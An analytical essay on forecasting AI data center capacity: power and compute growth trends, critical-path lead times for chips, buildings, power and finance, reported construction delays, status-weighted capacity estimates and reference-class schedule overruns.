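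In September 2026 Axel Campos and Cottier repeated the analysis for electric power. They measured IT power, the power available to chips, servers and other computing equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch AI reports growth of 2.3x a year since mid-2024 (90 percent confidence interval 1.9x to 2.7x), or a doubling every ten months. The fit uses only six records, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site exceeded its own previous record.

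Dividing the growth factor for computing capacity (3.3) by the one for power (2.3) implies that newer chips raised the computing capacity per watt of the record-holding sites by about 1.4x a year. A shortfall in power is therefore better evidence about construction than a shortfall in computing capacity, which also depends on the chips.

By this measure, the frontier was slightly behind the trend in late November 2026. Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of capacity, compared with about 1,400 MW on the trend line, so the lag was less than two months. This estimate can change quickly as Epoch AI revises its data. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW, which would have meant a lag of between three and four months.

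The lag in power becomes much larger in 2028. Epoch AI expects records of 1,676 MW at Hyperion in January, 1,925 MW at New Carlisle in March and 2,263 MW at Fairwater Wisconsin in May. Each is about half of what the trend predicts, which puts these sites one doubling time behind, or ten to eleven months at the growth rate of the past two years. Computing capacity is only two months behind in January 2028, which confirms how much of its recovery comes from Rubin.

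Campos and Cottier tested for a slowdown in the data by comparing a single straight line with one that bends. They used the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The bent line scored 6.8 points better, with growth of only 1.5x a year after the bend, a doubling every 20 months. They considered this weak evidence at most, since all the points after the bend are projections. When they added random errors to the past data, the growth factor ranged from 1.5x to 2.9x, and at the slower rates all the planned sites would fit the existing trend.

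A single delay of ten or eleven months during 2027, with no change in the growth rate, would also explain these projections. Taken alone, the three records in 2028 grow by 2.3x a year, the same as the old trend, and their lag behind that trend hardly changes between January and May. But three points within five months can't establish that there was a single delay, because each date may be wrong by six months.

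Starting from Fairwater's 2,263 MW in May 2028, two more years of growth at 2.3x per year would produce a site of about 12 GW, compared with about 5 GW at 1.5x. A forecaster can use a single estimate of the delay up to early 2028, but for later years should calculate both paths and give each a probability.

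## Finding the stage that sets the delivery date

A data center opens only when its slowest stage is ready, so a forecaster cannot simply add a supplier's announced delay to the opening date.

### The critical path

A project takes as long as its longest chain of stages that have to follow one another, which project planners call the "critical path". Suppose a company starts work on a data center in January 2027 by applying for a power connection, starting construction and ordering the chips, all at the same time. Once the power connection, building and chips are ready, it needs another three months to install and test the machines.

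| Stage | Time needed | Ready | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power connection | 24 months | January 2029 | none |
| Building | 18 months | July 2028 | 6 months |
| Chips | 15 months | April 2028 | 9 months |

The four durations add up to 60 months, but the site opens after 27, in April 2029, because only the power connection and the installation are on the critical path. If the chips arrive six months late, in October 2028, the site still opens on time because it has no power until January 2029. If they arrive a year late, the site opens three months late. Any delay to the power connection delays the opening by the same amount.

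For the same reason, the company can gain only so much by hurrying. If it got its power a year early, the site would open only six months sooner, because the building would then be the last thing to finish.

Spare time also protects against delays. If a company ordered its chips and building for January 2029 too, nothing would sit idle, but a delay to any one of the three would postpone the opening.

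Even a slow stage can stay off the critical path if it starts early. On TSMC's earnings call in early 2026, management said that the main cloud companies had planned their power supplies five to six years earlier (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

### Lead times for chips

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow as an AI company invests more in compute.

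| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Have a chip plant substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new advanced chip plant built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

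The half-year estimate for buying chips is based on cases such as Meta's Research SuperCluster, where adding 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips took six months. The estimate assumes that manufacturers have chips to sell. By June 2026, shortages of memory and packaging were restricting companies' access to AI chips, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). Half a year is now better treated as a minimum for a new customer.

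The table has no separate rows for packaging and memory. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. This is good evidence that packaging was scarcer than wafers for at least some customers. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion on packaging, testing and a few smaller items. Chuang (2026), in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, instead identifies memory as the main bottleneck.

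Edelman and Ho estimate that upgrading an existing plant takes about two years. The machines come largely from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order. The plant then has to install them and reduce the number of defective chips. TSMC's second plant in Arizona fits this estimate fairly well. On the company's April earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said that the building was complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that by October the company had moved the start to the third quarter of 2027. Even with a third-quarter start, volume production would begin more than a year after the building was finished.

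TSMC can also convert machines that make an older generation of chips, which avoids the wait for a new building. Machines may become harder to get, though. In July the company's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but in October he said equipment was in tight supply.

Wei said in April that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The total of three to five years is close to Edelman and Ho's four to five, which include time for permits. In July Wei gave a figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new generation of chip technology, so it doesn't apply to extra plants of an existing type.

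TSMC sometimes announces much shorter times. In October it said it would build another plant in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. But planning may have started well before the announcement, and a plant begins volume production before it reaches full output. By Wei's general figures, a plant TSMC approved in December 2026 would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Chip supply in 2027 and most of 2028 therefore depends on plants that already exist or are under construction.

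### Lead times for buildings and power

Edelman and Ho allowed one to two years for an ordinary data center and up to three for a very large one. They noted that Meta expected its Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW only in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. By September 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to pass that level by January 2028, about two years sooner.

When estimating construction times, Epoch AI assumes that a data center first operates 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI moves the date back if satellite images or documents show no cooling or power equipment by then.

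Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, as saying that deliveries of transformers, which convert grid electricity to a voltage a site can use, had stretched to as late as 2029. That would be a wait of about three years, but the figure is secondhand and describes the longest waits, so a forecaster shouldn't use it as an average. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also lists shortages of equipment and labor and growing public opposition, and cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will open within two years.

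The estimate for power plants needs the largest correction. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Edelman and Ho chose two to three because they thought AI demand would remove some of the obstacles. But in July 2026 GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A new customer would wait about four and a half years or more for the turbine alone. This wait does not apply to every data center, because some customers reserved earlier and some developers may use smaller on-site generators.

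### Finance

None of these stages can start without money, and a shortage would delay many projects at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders later committed nearly $50 billion in debt for computers and data centers, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

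About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when customers install TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 percent interest, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which investors lent on Anthropic's own credit, pays 8.5 percent. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

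The other $15.2 billion pays for five data center sites with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders provided this money before construction started. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

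An article in The Information argues the opposite, that capital is now the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030. Together they imply about $7 trillion of investment. This total suggests that Anthropic's loans are a weak test of what will happen by 2030, though it does not show that lenders are refusing to fund projects today. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the computers alone would cost up to $700 billion, and the guarantors would have to guarantee far more debt than they do now.

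The largest cloud companies are also less able to fund their capital spending from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Financing therefore seems a serious risk for the later years of a forecast to 2030, but a minor one for 2027.

### The binding constraint in late 2026

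The supply of advanced chips was probably the binding constraint worldwide in late 2026, although power and construction limited many individual sites.

Early in the year, TSMC's management said that its wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI. In April a JPMorgan analyst told Wei that TSMC's customers called wafers their biggest constraint. By July Wei was describing packaging as a limit on customers' growth. In September Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that advanced wafers and packaging were both still in short supply.

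Much of this evidence comes from TSMC, which benefits when customers believe its products are scarce. But TSMC would also suffer if it built plants for chips that nobody could install, so it has a reason to find out whether data centers will be ready for them. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the buildings and racks at AI data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centers, and that the results were good.

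Others identify different bottlenecks. Hoffman considered electrical transformers the main one for the United States. In October, Liu (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at an industry forum saw constraints well beyond chips, including the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding. Nadella's complaint about chips he couldn't plug in dates from late 2025 and concerned one company.

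Unused chips or unused data center space would be better evidence of the bottleneck than growth rates. Chips pile up in warehouses when buildings or power are holding up delivery, and powered halls sit without racks when chips are. Wei's account of the inspections points toward a shortage of chips, although it is only one company's account. A Stanford course page names energy as the bottleneck because energy capacity grows 15 percent a year and chip production 45 percent. Those rates don't show which is in short supply, because a slowly growing supply can have plenty of room left and a scarce one can grow quickly. The comparison also ignores gains in computing per watt.

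Which stage sets the delivery date also depends on the quantity being forecast, since chips meant for a late building can often run elsewhere. A forecaster estimating the world's stock of running chips up to 2028 should therefore count chip production delays in full, but count building delays only to the extent that owners have nowhere else to put the chips. A forecaster estimating the capacity of one named site should focus mostly on power and construction.

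The two kinds of supply affect each other over time. If enough data centers fell behind schedule, TSMC's inspectors would notice and the company might build fewer plants. Since a plant takes three to five years to reach full output, the resulting chip shortage could last long after the data centers had caught up.

### Epoch AI's lead-time rule

Edelman and Ho used their table to argue that the growth of compute would soon slow. Larger investments depend on slower kinds of construction, so lead times grow with scale. Investors are also unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once, given the enormous cost and uncertain returns. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see what the resulting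 products earn before deciding on the next one. If so, longer lead times mean longer waits between rounds of investment.

Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this amount was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, a cluster worth a trillion dollars would arrive around 2030. With the longer lead times, they expect it around 2035.

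The table supports a rise of roughly a year for each tenfold increase, which is about the slope of a straight line fitted to the middle of each range. Much of that slope comes from the last row, the new chip plant. Leaving out that row lowers the slope to about nine months.

The five-year delay is harder to explain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase adds one year to the arrival date, the delay is less than two years, and the cluster arrives around 2032. Near the end of the essay, Edelman and Ho also say that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase. Eight months would give a delay of about 14 months.

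A five-year delay is possible if the delays compound. Suppose the company grows in steps of 2.2x, which used to take a year each, and finishes each step before starting the next. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it lengthens the lead time by another four months. The five steps therefore take 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months longer than they used to, a total delay of 60 months. After the fifth step, the company has nearly $800 billion worth of compute. With the tenfold steps that Edelman and Ho use as their illustration, the same reasoning gives a delay of only about two years and eight months.

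The result depends heavily on how often companies wait for one project to finish before starting the next, and there is good reason to doubt that they wait every time. According to the table, a $15 billion investment already has a lead time of two to three years. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion to $13 billion in the year to mid-2025. To grow that fast, it must have started new projects, or rented from companies that had, while earlier ones were still under way.

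Edelman and Ho raise a similar doubt. They assume that investors have to see a deployed product before they can judge its returns, but they accept that better benchmarks might give investors enough information in advance. Anthropic's loans are also evidence of this, since lenders paid for data centers before construction had begun and before most of the revenue had appeared. TSMC is more cautious. Wei said in July that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that the sum of their demands was "not a truth", and that TSMC made its own judgment of how much to build.

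### Colossus and other reasons for doubt

Companies can also shorten lead times. xAI built Colossus, a cluster with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, about a sixth of the time that Edelman and Ho consider typical for a project of that size. It saved time by using an existing factory building in Memphis. Colossus is a single, exceptional case, but it shows that a determined company can remove most of the construction time from the critical path.

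xAI's fast construction doesn't show that anyone can speed up chip production in the same way. xAI bought accelerators that Nvidia was already making in large numbers, and nobody has built an advanced chip plant in a few months. Wei repeatedly told analysts that there were "no shortcuts". Fast data center construction therefore helps most when chips are plentiful, and mainly determines which company gets to use them when they are scarce.

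Edelman and Ho suggested that governments could speed up construction with enough money and political will, that developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and that robots and AI might eventually do some of the work. They also noted that construction could take longer than they estimated, because they did not allow for the time needed to train enough workers. Overall, they still expected a slowdown, but were less confident about its size.

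The rule applies more to a company's compute stock than to its training runs. Edelman and Ho thought training compute could keep growing 5x a year until between late 2026 and late 2027, because developers could use a larger fraction of their chips for training. After that, its growth would have to slow too.

Applying the rule also requires converting spending into computing capacity. The lead times in the table depend on dollars invested, and OpenAI's spending grew 2.2x a year while its computing capacity grew about 4x. At those rates, capacity grows by about 1.8 orders of magnitude for each tenfold increase in spending, so an extra year per tenfold increase in spending is about seven months per tenfold increase in capacity. If each tenfold increase in spending adds between four months and a year, and the delays don't compound, growth in the compute stock falls from 4x to between 3.5x and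 2.8x a year. As with the cafés, the slowdown would be smaller or disappear if companies started projects early enough instead of waiting for earlier ones to finish.

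## Converting announced completion dates into expected ones

A forecaster who has found the slowest stage still needs to know how late such projects usually finish. In 2026, some analysts warned that up to half of the data centers due that year would be late, while others had barely changed their forecasts. They disagreed mainly because they were counting different projects.

### Reports of delays

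The best-known figures come from the energy research firm Sightline Climate. Its first data center outlook, published in February 2026, covered 777 sites larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of these sites, totaling at least 16 GW, were scheduled to open in 2026. Sightline Climate (2026) found that only about 5 GW of this capacity was under construction and predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW would not open by the end of the year.

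Sightline based this prediction on its record for 2025. Of 110 projects due that year, 26 percent were late and developers had quietly changed the dates of another 10 percent, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). In its own announcement, Sightline gives the 26 percent as a share of capacity, not of projects. The two shares can differ widely, because a count of projects gives a 50 MW building the same weight as a 1 GW campus.

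Sightline's construction data would support a much higher estimate of the share of 2026 capacity that will be late than the predicted 30 to 50 percent. Sightline analyst Wang (2026) gives typical building times of 12 to 18 months in *Data center outlook*. If nobody had started on 11 of the 16 GW by late February, nearly 70 percent should miss the year. The prediction implies that 8 to 11 GW will open on time, about twice what Sightline recorded as under construction. Sightline's data probably omitted some projects that were already being built.

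SynMax, an analytics company, uses satellite images to track construction. Its analysts look for cleared land, foundations and new structures, then compare the progress with the completion dates that companies give investors or that IIR Energy, a firm that tracks industrial projects, has on file. In spring 2026 the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that about 40 percent of US data center projects due that year would be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) describes one of them, a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle will equip for OpenAI. All 1.4 GW was supposedly due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed six cleared plots and building work on only one.

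Oracle replied that all its data centers for OpenAI were on time. Both sides could be right because, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer had promised only the first building for late 2026, and Epoch AI expected the full campus at the end of 2028.

In April, researchers at Oxford University's Smith School and the financial services company Marex estimated that 35 to 50 percent of planned AI data centers were behind schedule. They called inflated or postponed capacity "bragawatts." Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) doesn't state the number of projects or define "behind schedule," so it adds little to the other estimates.

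A count that the Financial Times published in October is even harder to turn into a rate. 정 (2026) reports in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* that a regulatory data company found at least 47 large US projects in 2026 that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that had failed to win approval. The count came without a total to divide by, and a withdrawn project may never open.

Withdrawals became more common. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter. That would pay for about 6 GW of buildings at the price per gigawatt of Anthropic's five sites. If the sum includes chips, it could cover as little as 1.3 GW, based on Huang's figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

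Most of these figures give the share of projects that are late, but not how late they are. Sightline checks only whether a site opened by 31 December, so a site due in January can be eleven months late and still count as on time, while one due in December counts as late after a few weeks.

Delays may change a compute forecast less than one would expect from the headlines. Suppose that 40 percent of planned capacity is six months late and the rest is on time. With compute growing 4x a year, the total is 20 percent below plan, or about two months behind. If 26 percent was already six months late in earlier years, a forecast that extends the past trend includes that delay, and the increase to 40 percent puts the total less than a month behind that forecast.

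### SemiAnalysis's objection

In June 2026, Knuhtsen, Barkin, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, disputed headlines saying that half of 2026 US data center capacity had been canceled. Over the previous six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that developers build and lease out. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* gave two main reasons why the headlines differed from this forecast.

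One is that Sightline's list is incomplete. Sightline had found about 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW due in the United States in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. This comparison is fair only if all of their capacity was due in 2026, which SemiAnalysis does not specify. But the investment bank Jefferies also counted more, with 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW due in 2026, as The Register reported in June. Jefferies' totals are about twice Sightline's, although both firms found roughly half of the capacity or a little less under construction.

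Most of the "delayed" capacity never had a realistic date. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no sign of work in satellite images. Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW site in Texas in 2026, but some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW for that year. Fermi told investors that it would have 1 GW of power by the end of 2026, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that the company had not started its first buildings. SemiAnalysis puts speculative projects like these in 2028 or later.

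Developers have good reason to announce more than they will build. They often pursue many sites in parallel to find out which can get permits and power fastest, according to Latitude Media (2026). If a developer drops four sites and builds the fifth, a tracker may record four cancellations even though the developer has lost no capacity.

SemiAnalysis has made only small revisions to its forecast, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. It had already moved doubtful projects to later years, so the small revisions are not evidence that developers meet their own dates. A forecaster needs to make only a small correction to SemiAnalysis's figures but a large one to dates taken from press releases.

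All three firms also have something to sell. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June and launched a data center product. Zou and Taylor promoted it in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* by claiming that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. SynMax sells its satellite data to investors, who need it more if they distrust official dates. SemiAnalysis sells a competing model and describes its rivals' estimates as careless work by AI. Marex, which funded the Oxford research, serves clients who trade on commodity prices.

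### What opened

The best way to test completion dates is to save a list of them in advance and later compare it with what opened. SynMax did this with a list from 8 September 2025 that had 11 GW of US capacity due by June 2026. SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* reports that only 5.5 GW of that capacity opened on time, although 10 GW opened across the whole market.

Half of the listed capacity was late, much as the headlines suggested, and the announced date for a named site had about an even chance of being met. Adding up the listed capacity by announced date still gave nearly the right total nine months ahead. The actual total was only 9 percent lower because other sites made up most of the shortfall, not because the announced dates were accurate.

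Some of the extra capacity probably came from conversions, which need little visible construction. For example, IIR Energy still listed the first phase of Galaxy's Helios site, a former Bitcoin mine, for 30 November 2026 when a drone with a thermal camera found it running on 31 July (SynMax, *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational*).

SynMax was better at identifying impossible dates. It calculated the earliest date each site could physically finish, and 2.2 GW of capacity had an official date before that. All of it was late except one 30 MW site. SynMax evaluated its own product, but the result is plausible because a site with no foundations can't open within a few months.

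SynMax's *Placing the Bust* found that, as of August, only 10 percent of the US capacity due in 2026 showed no activity on the ground. This supports SemiAnalysis's forecast that the United States would add 21 GW during the year. But the figure understates delays, because late projects drop out of the group when their owners announce new dates. Two months earlier, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* reported that companies had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. Sites that had only been cleared by August may also not open by December, and a full count for 2026 won't be available until 2027.

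At large sites that are well under way, delays of a few months seem normal. In April, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) moved its date for Abilene to reach 600 MW from the start of April to late May, and its date for the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing capacity roughly doubled between May and late November, which fits the later dates.

The outlook for 2027 is worse. IIR Energy expected about 37 GW to open in the United States that year, but developers had not begun to clear land for about 20 GW of it by 4 August 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a site where clearing began that month would typically open in February 2028. SynMax therefore expected only a little over 20 GW to open in 2027.

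Ten days later, SynMax put the uncleared capacity at 14 GW, or 39 percent of the total, without explaining the change. Subtracting that from the implied total of 36 GW leaves 22 GW, which agrees with SynMax's forecast. If SemiAnalysis is right that 2026 added 21 GW, annual additions would hardly grow in 2027. Other sites could again make up part of the shortfall, but a new site is less likely to do so than a conversion.

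### Three late sites

The lengths of individual delays vary enormously, as three cases from Knuhtsen and colleagues illustrate.

Nebius, which rents out AI computing, has a 300 MW site in New Jersey. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States and planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In June it moved the first delivery to August because suppliers were late. The shell went up quickly, but the cooling and electrical systems took much longer. About 25 MW was ready in October, and in mid-December workers were still installing the cooling units for the next 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne completed the 50 MW in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months.

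That is more than twice the planned time, but still fast for the industry. The site also shows why forecasters should record each phase separately. At the end of 2025 it had a quarter of its promised capacity, but a forecaster who marked whole projects as late would have counted none of it.

Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin mining company, was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave. When it reported its results for the third quarter of 2024, it planned to begin deliveries to CoreWeave, at Denton and elsewhere, by the end of June 2025. A quarter later it reported permit problems, added 70 MW to the Denton plan and promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. It also had to redesign some infrastructure because Nvidia had changed its GB200 systems. In mid-2025 it blamed weather and construction for further delays. On 29 October, satellite images of Denton showed several buildings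 with no cooling units, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the company would miss its year-end target. Several ordinary problems had combined to delay the project, as in Kahneman and Tversky's account of the planning fallacy.

The third site is Project Jupiter, which the developer STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. It was originally scheduled to be operating in the fourth quarter of 2026. It was to run on two private gas power plants, each planned to stay just below the pollution level that triggers a stricter permit. In December 2025, state officials found that one of them could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the 250-ton threshold. In March, after receiving about 7,155 comments, they postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing.

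Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead, which pollute far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and the site had no pipeline. In March, the state had refused to let the proposed pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. The contract required gas by 15 August 2026. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

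Oracle disagrees, and told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. 정 reports that in September Oracle warned its partners that power might be late but kept the planned start date. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that by 20 October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice to protect itself legally if events outside its control delay or end the project. The notice may be only a precaution, but it makes the 2027 date hard to rely on.

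In Epoch AI's September data, this site would hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, the most of any data center listed. If SemiAnalysis is right, it would have none by then.

### How grid operators screen requests

Grid operators must judge which requests for power are credible before they build lines and power stations. In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, compared with the record demand of about 85 GW it has met. Data centers made up over 87 percent of the requests, or at least 357 GW, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that "phantom" demand. This would leave about 46 GW, or 13 percent of what data centers requested.

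That discount comes from SemiAnalysis, not ERCOT. Texas reduces the queue through a state law, Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept rules for cutting their power use. Speculative requests slowed after the law took effect. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes similar methods elsewhere, such as minimum readiness standards and financial commitments. Texas has also begun to study requests in groups, a process called Batch Zero, but BloombergNEF found no evidence yet that this helps.

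A forecaster has to know whether a figure covers projects before or after such a screen. A 13 percent chance of completion may be accurate for the unscreened queue, but it would be far too low for projects that have paid their deposits and signed contracts. Nationally, about 183 GW of proposed data centers had signed agreements with utilities by August 2026, while developers of another 600 GW were still looking for power.

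### Weighting capacity by status

To convert announced dates into a forecast, we can sort the planned capacity by how far each phase has progressed. SemiAnalysis considers a project credible once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following: land, a definite source of power, and permits. Orders for slow-to-arrive equipment are further evidence. This suggests four groups:

- announced, with little secured
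- permitted, with land, power and permits mostly in place
- under construction
- energized, meaning that the site has power and the operator is installing or testing machines

Each group needs a chance of ever being completed and a spread of likely slips. The expected capacity at a given date is then the sum, over all phases, of

capacity × chance of completion × chance of opening by that date if completed

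The example below uses invented numbers for a region where developers have announced 20 GW for 2027. The "open by" columns give the share of eventually completed capacity running at the end of each year.

| Status at end of 2026 | Announced for 2027 | Chance of completion | Open by end of 2027 | Open by end of 2028 | Expected, end of 2027 | Expected, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energized | 2 GW | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.8 GW | 2.0 GW |
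| Under construction | 5 GW | 95% | 60% | 95% | 2.9 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Permitted | 3 GW | 70% | 20% | 60% | 0.4 GW | 1.3 GW |
| Announced | 10 GW | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Total | 20 GW | | | | 5.1 GW | 8.3 GW |

About 75 percent of this capacity will miss its date, but the figure falls to about half if we exclude projects that have only been announced. If developers announced another 10 GW with no land or permits, the first figure would rise to 83 percent, but the region would still have 5.1 GW of new capacity at the end of 2027. Sightline and SemiAnalysis essentially disagree about which projects to count.

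The list will also miss some sites, so suppose those sites add 1 GW (also invented) by the end of 2027. If the region started the year with 15 GW running, it would finish with about 21 GW. A forecast that included every announced project would have been 35 GW, and at that forecast's growth rate the region would be seven months behind. A forecast that left out the merely announced projects would have been 25 GW and would need a correction of only four months at its own growth rate.

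In a real forecast, the SynMax data can replace some of these guesses. If a developer has not cleared the land 18 months before the promised date, the chance of opening on time is below half. A reasonable first estimate for a single site is the later of the announced date and 18 months after land clearing. A forecast should assume longer delays for sites by new developers, since Sightline found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies. According to a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week, first-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline.

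The distribution of delays should also include a few very long ones. If delays of 3, 6 and 24 months are equally likely, the median is 6 months but the average is 11. Data centers of this size are too new to show how common the longest delays are, so schedule records from other kinds of projects are useful.

Adding up the averages gives a sensible central estimate but doesn't show how much the total could vary. A shortage of electricians or transformers can delay many sites at once, so the errors do not cancel out as they would for unrelated projects. In the example, if a shortage reduced the on-time share of sites under construction from 60 to 40 percent, the 5.1 GW expected by the end of 2027 would fall by nearly 1 GW. A forecaster should calculate separate totals for a normal year and a year of shortages, then give each a probability.

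## Choosing between megaproject and modular reference classes

Large AI data centers are so new that forecasters have to estimate their delays from the schedule records of older kinds of projects, and those records differ widely. A campus planned to take 36 months would finish eight months late if it had the average overrun of wind farms, and 23 months late if it had that of nuclear power plants.

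### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects, instead of from the details of its own plan. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea as a remedy for the planning fallacy. The project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects. It has to be large enough for meaningful statistics, but its members must really resemble the new project.
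2. Find the distribution of results in that class, such as the shares of projects that finished on time, 20 percent late or 100 percent late.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. Unless there is evidence that it differs from the others, the forecast is the class average, with the spread of the class as its range.

Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to need 18 to 30 more months. When asked how similar teams had done from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He said this team was slightly worse than those. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

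The last question to the expert helps identify good reasons to depart from the class average, such as a developer having already finished three copies of the same building on time. A developer's confidence or hurry is not enough, because the developers of the late projects were usually confident too.

Even a good reason justifies only a partial adjustment. Suppose the class average is a 34 percent overrun and a developer's record suggests 10 percent. If such judgments have had a correlation of 0.5 with actual results, the forecast should move halfway from 34 to 10, to 22 percent.

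### Overruns by type of project

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) compares the planned and actual durations of many kinds of project, from the decision to build until the start of operation. It was written for a Canadian public inquiry into a hydroelectric dam. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives newer cost figures from 11,011 projects of 23 types. The table combines figures from both.

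| Type of project | Average schedule overrun | Share that finished late | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 65% | 93% | 120% |
| Rail | 48% | 80% | 39% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% | 75% |
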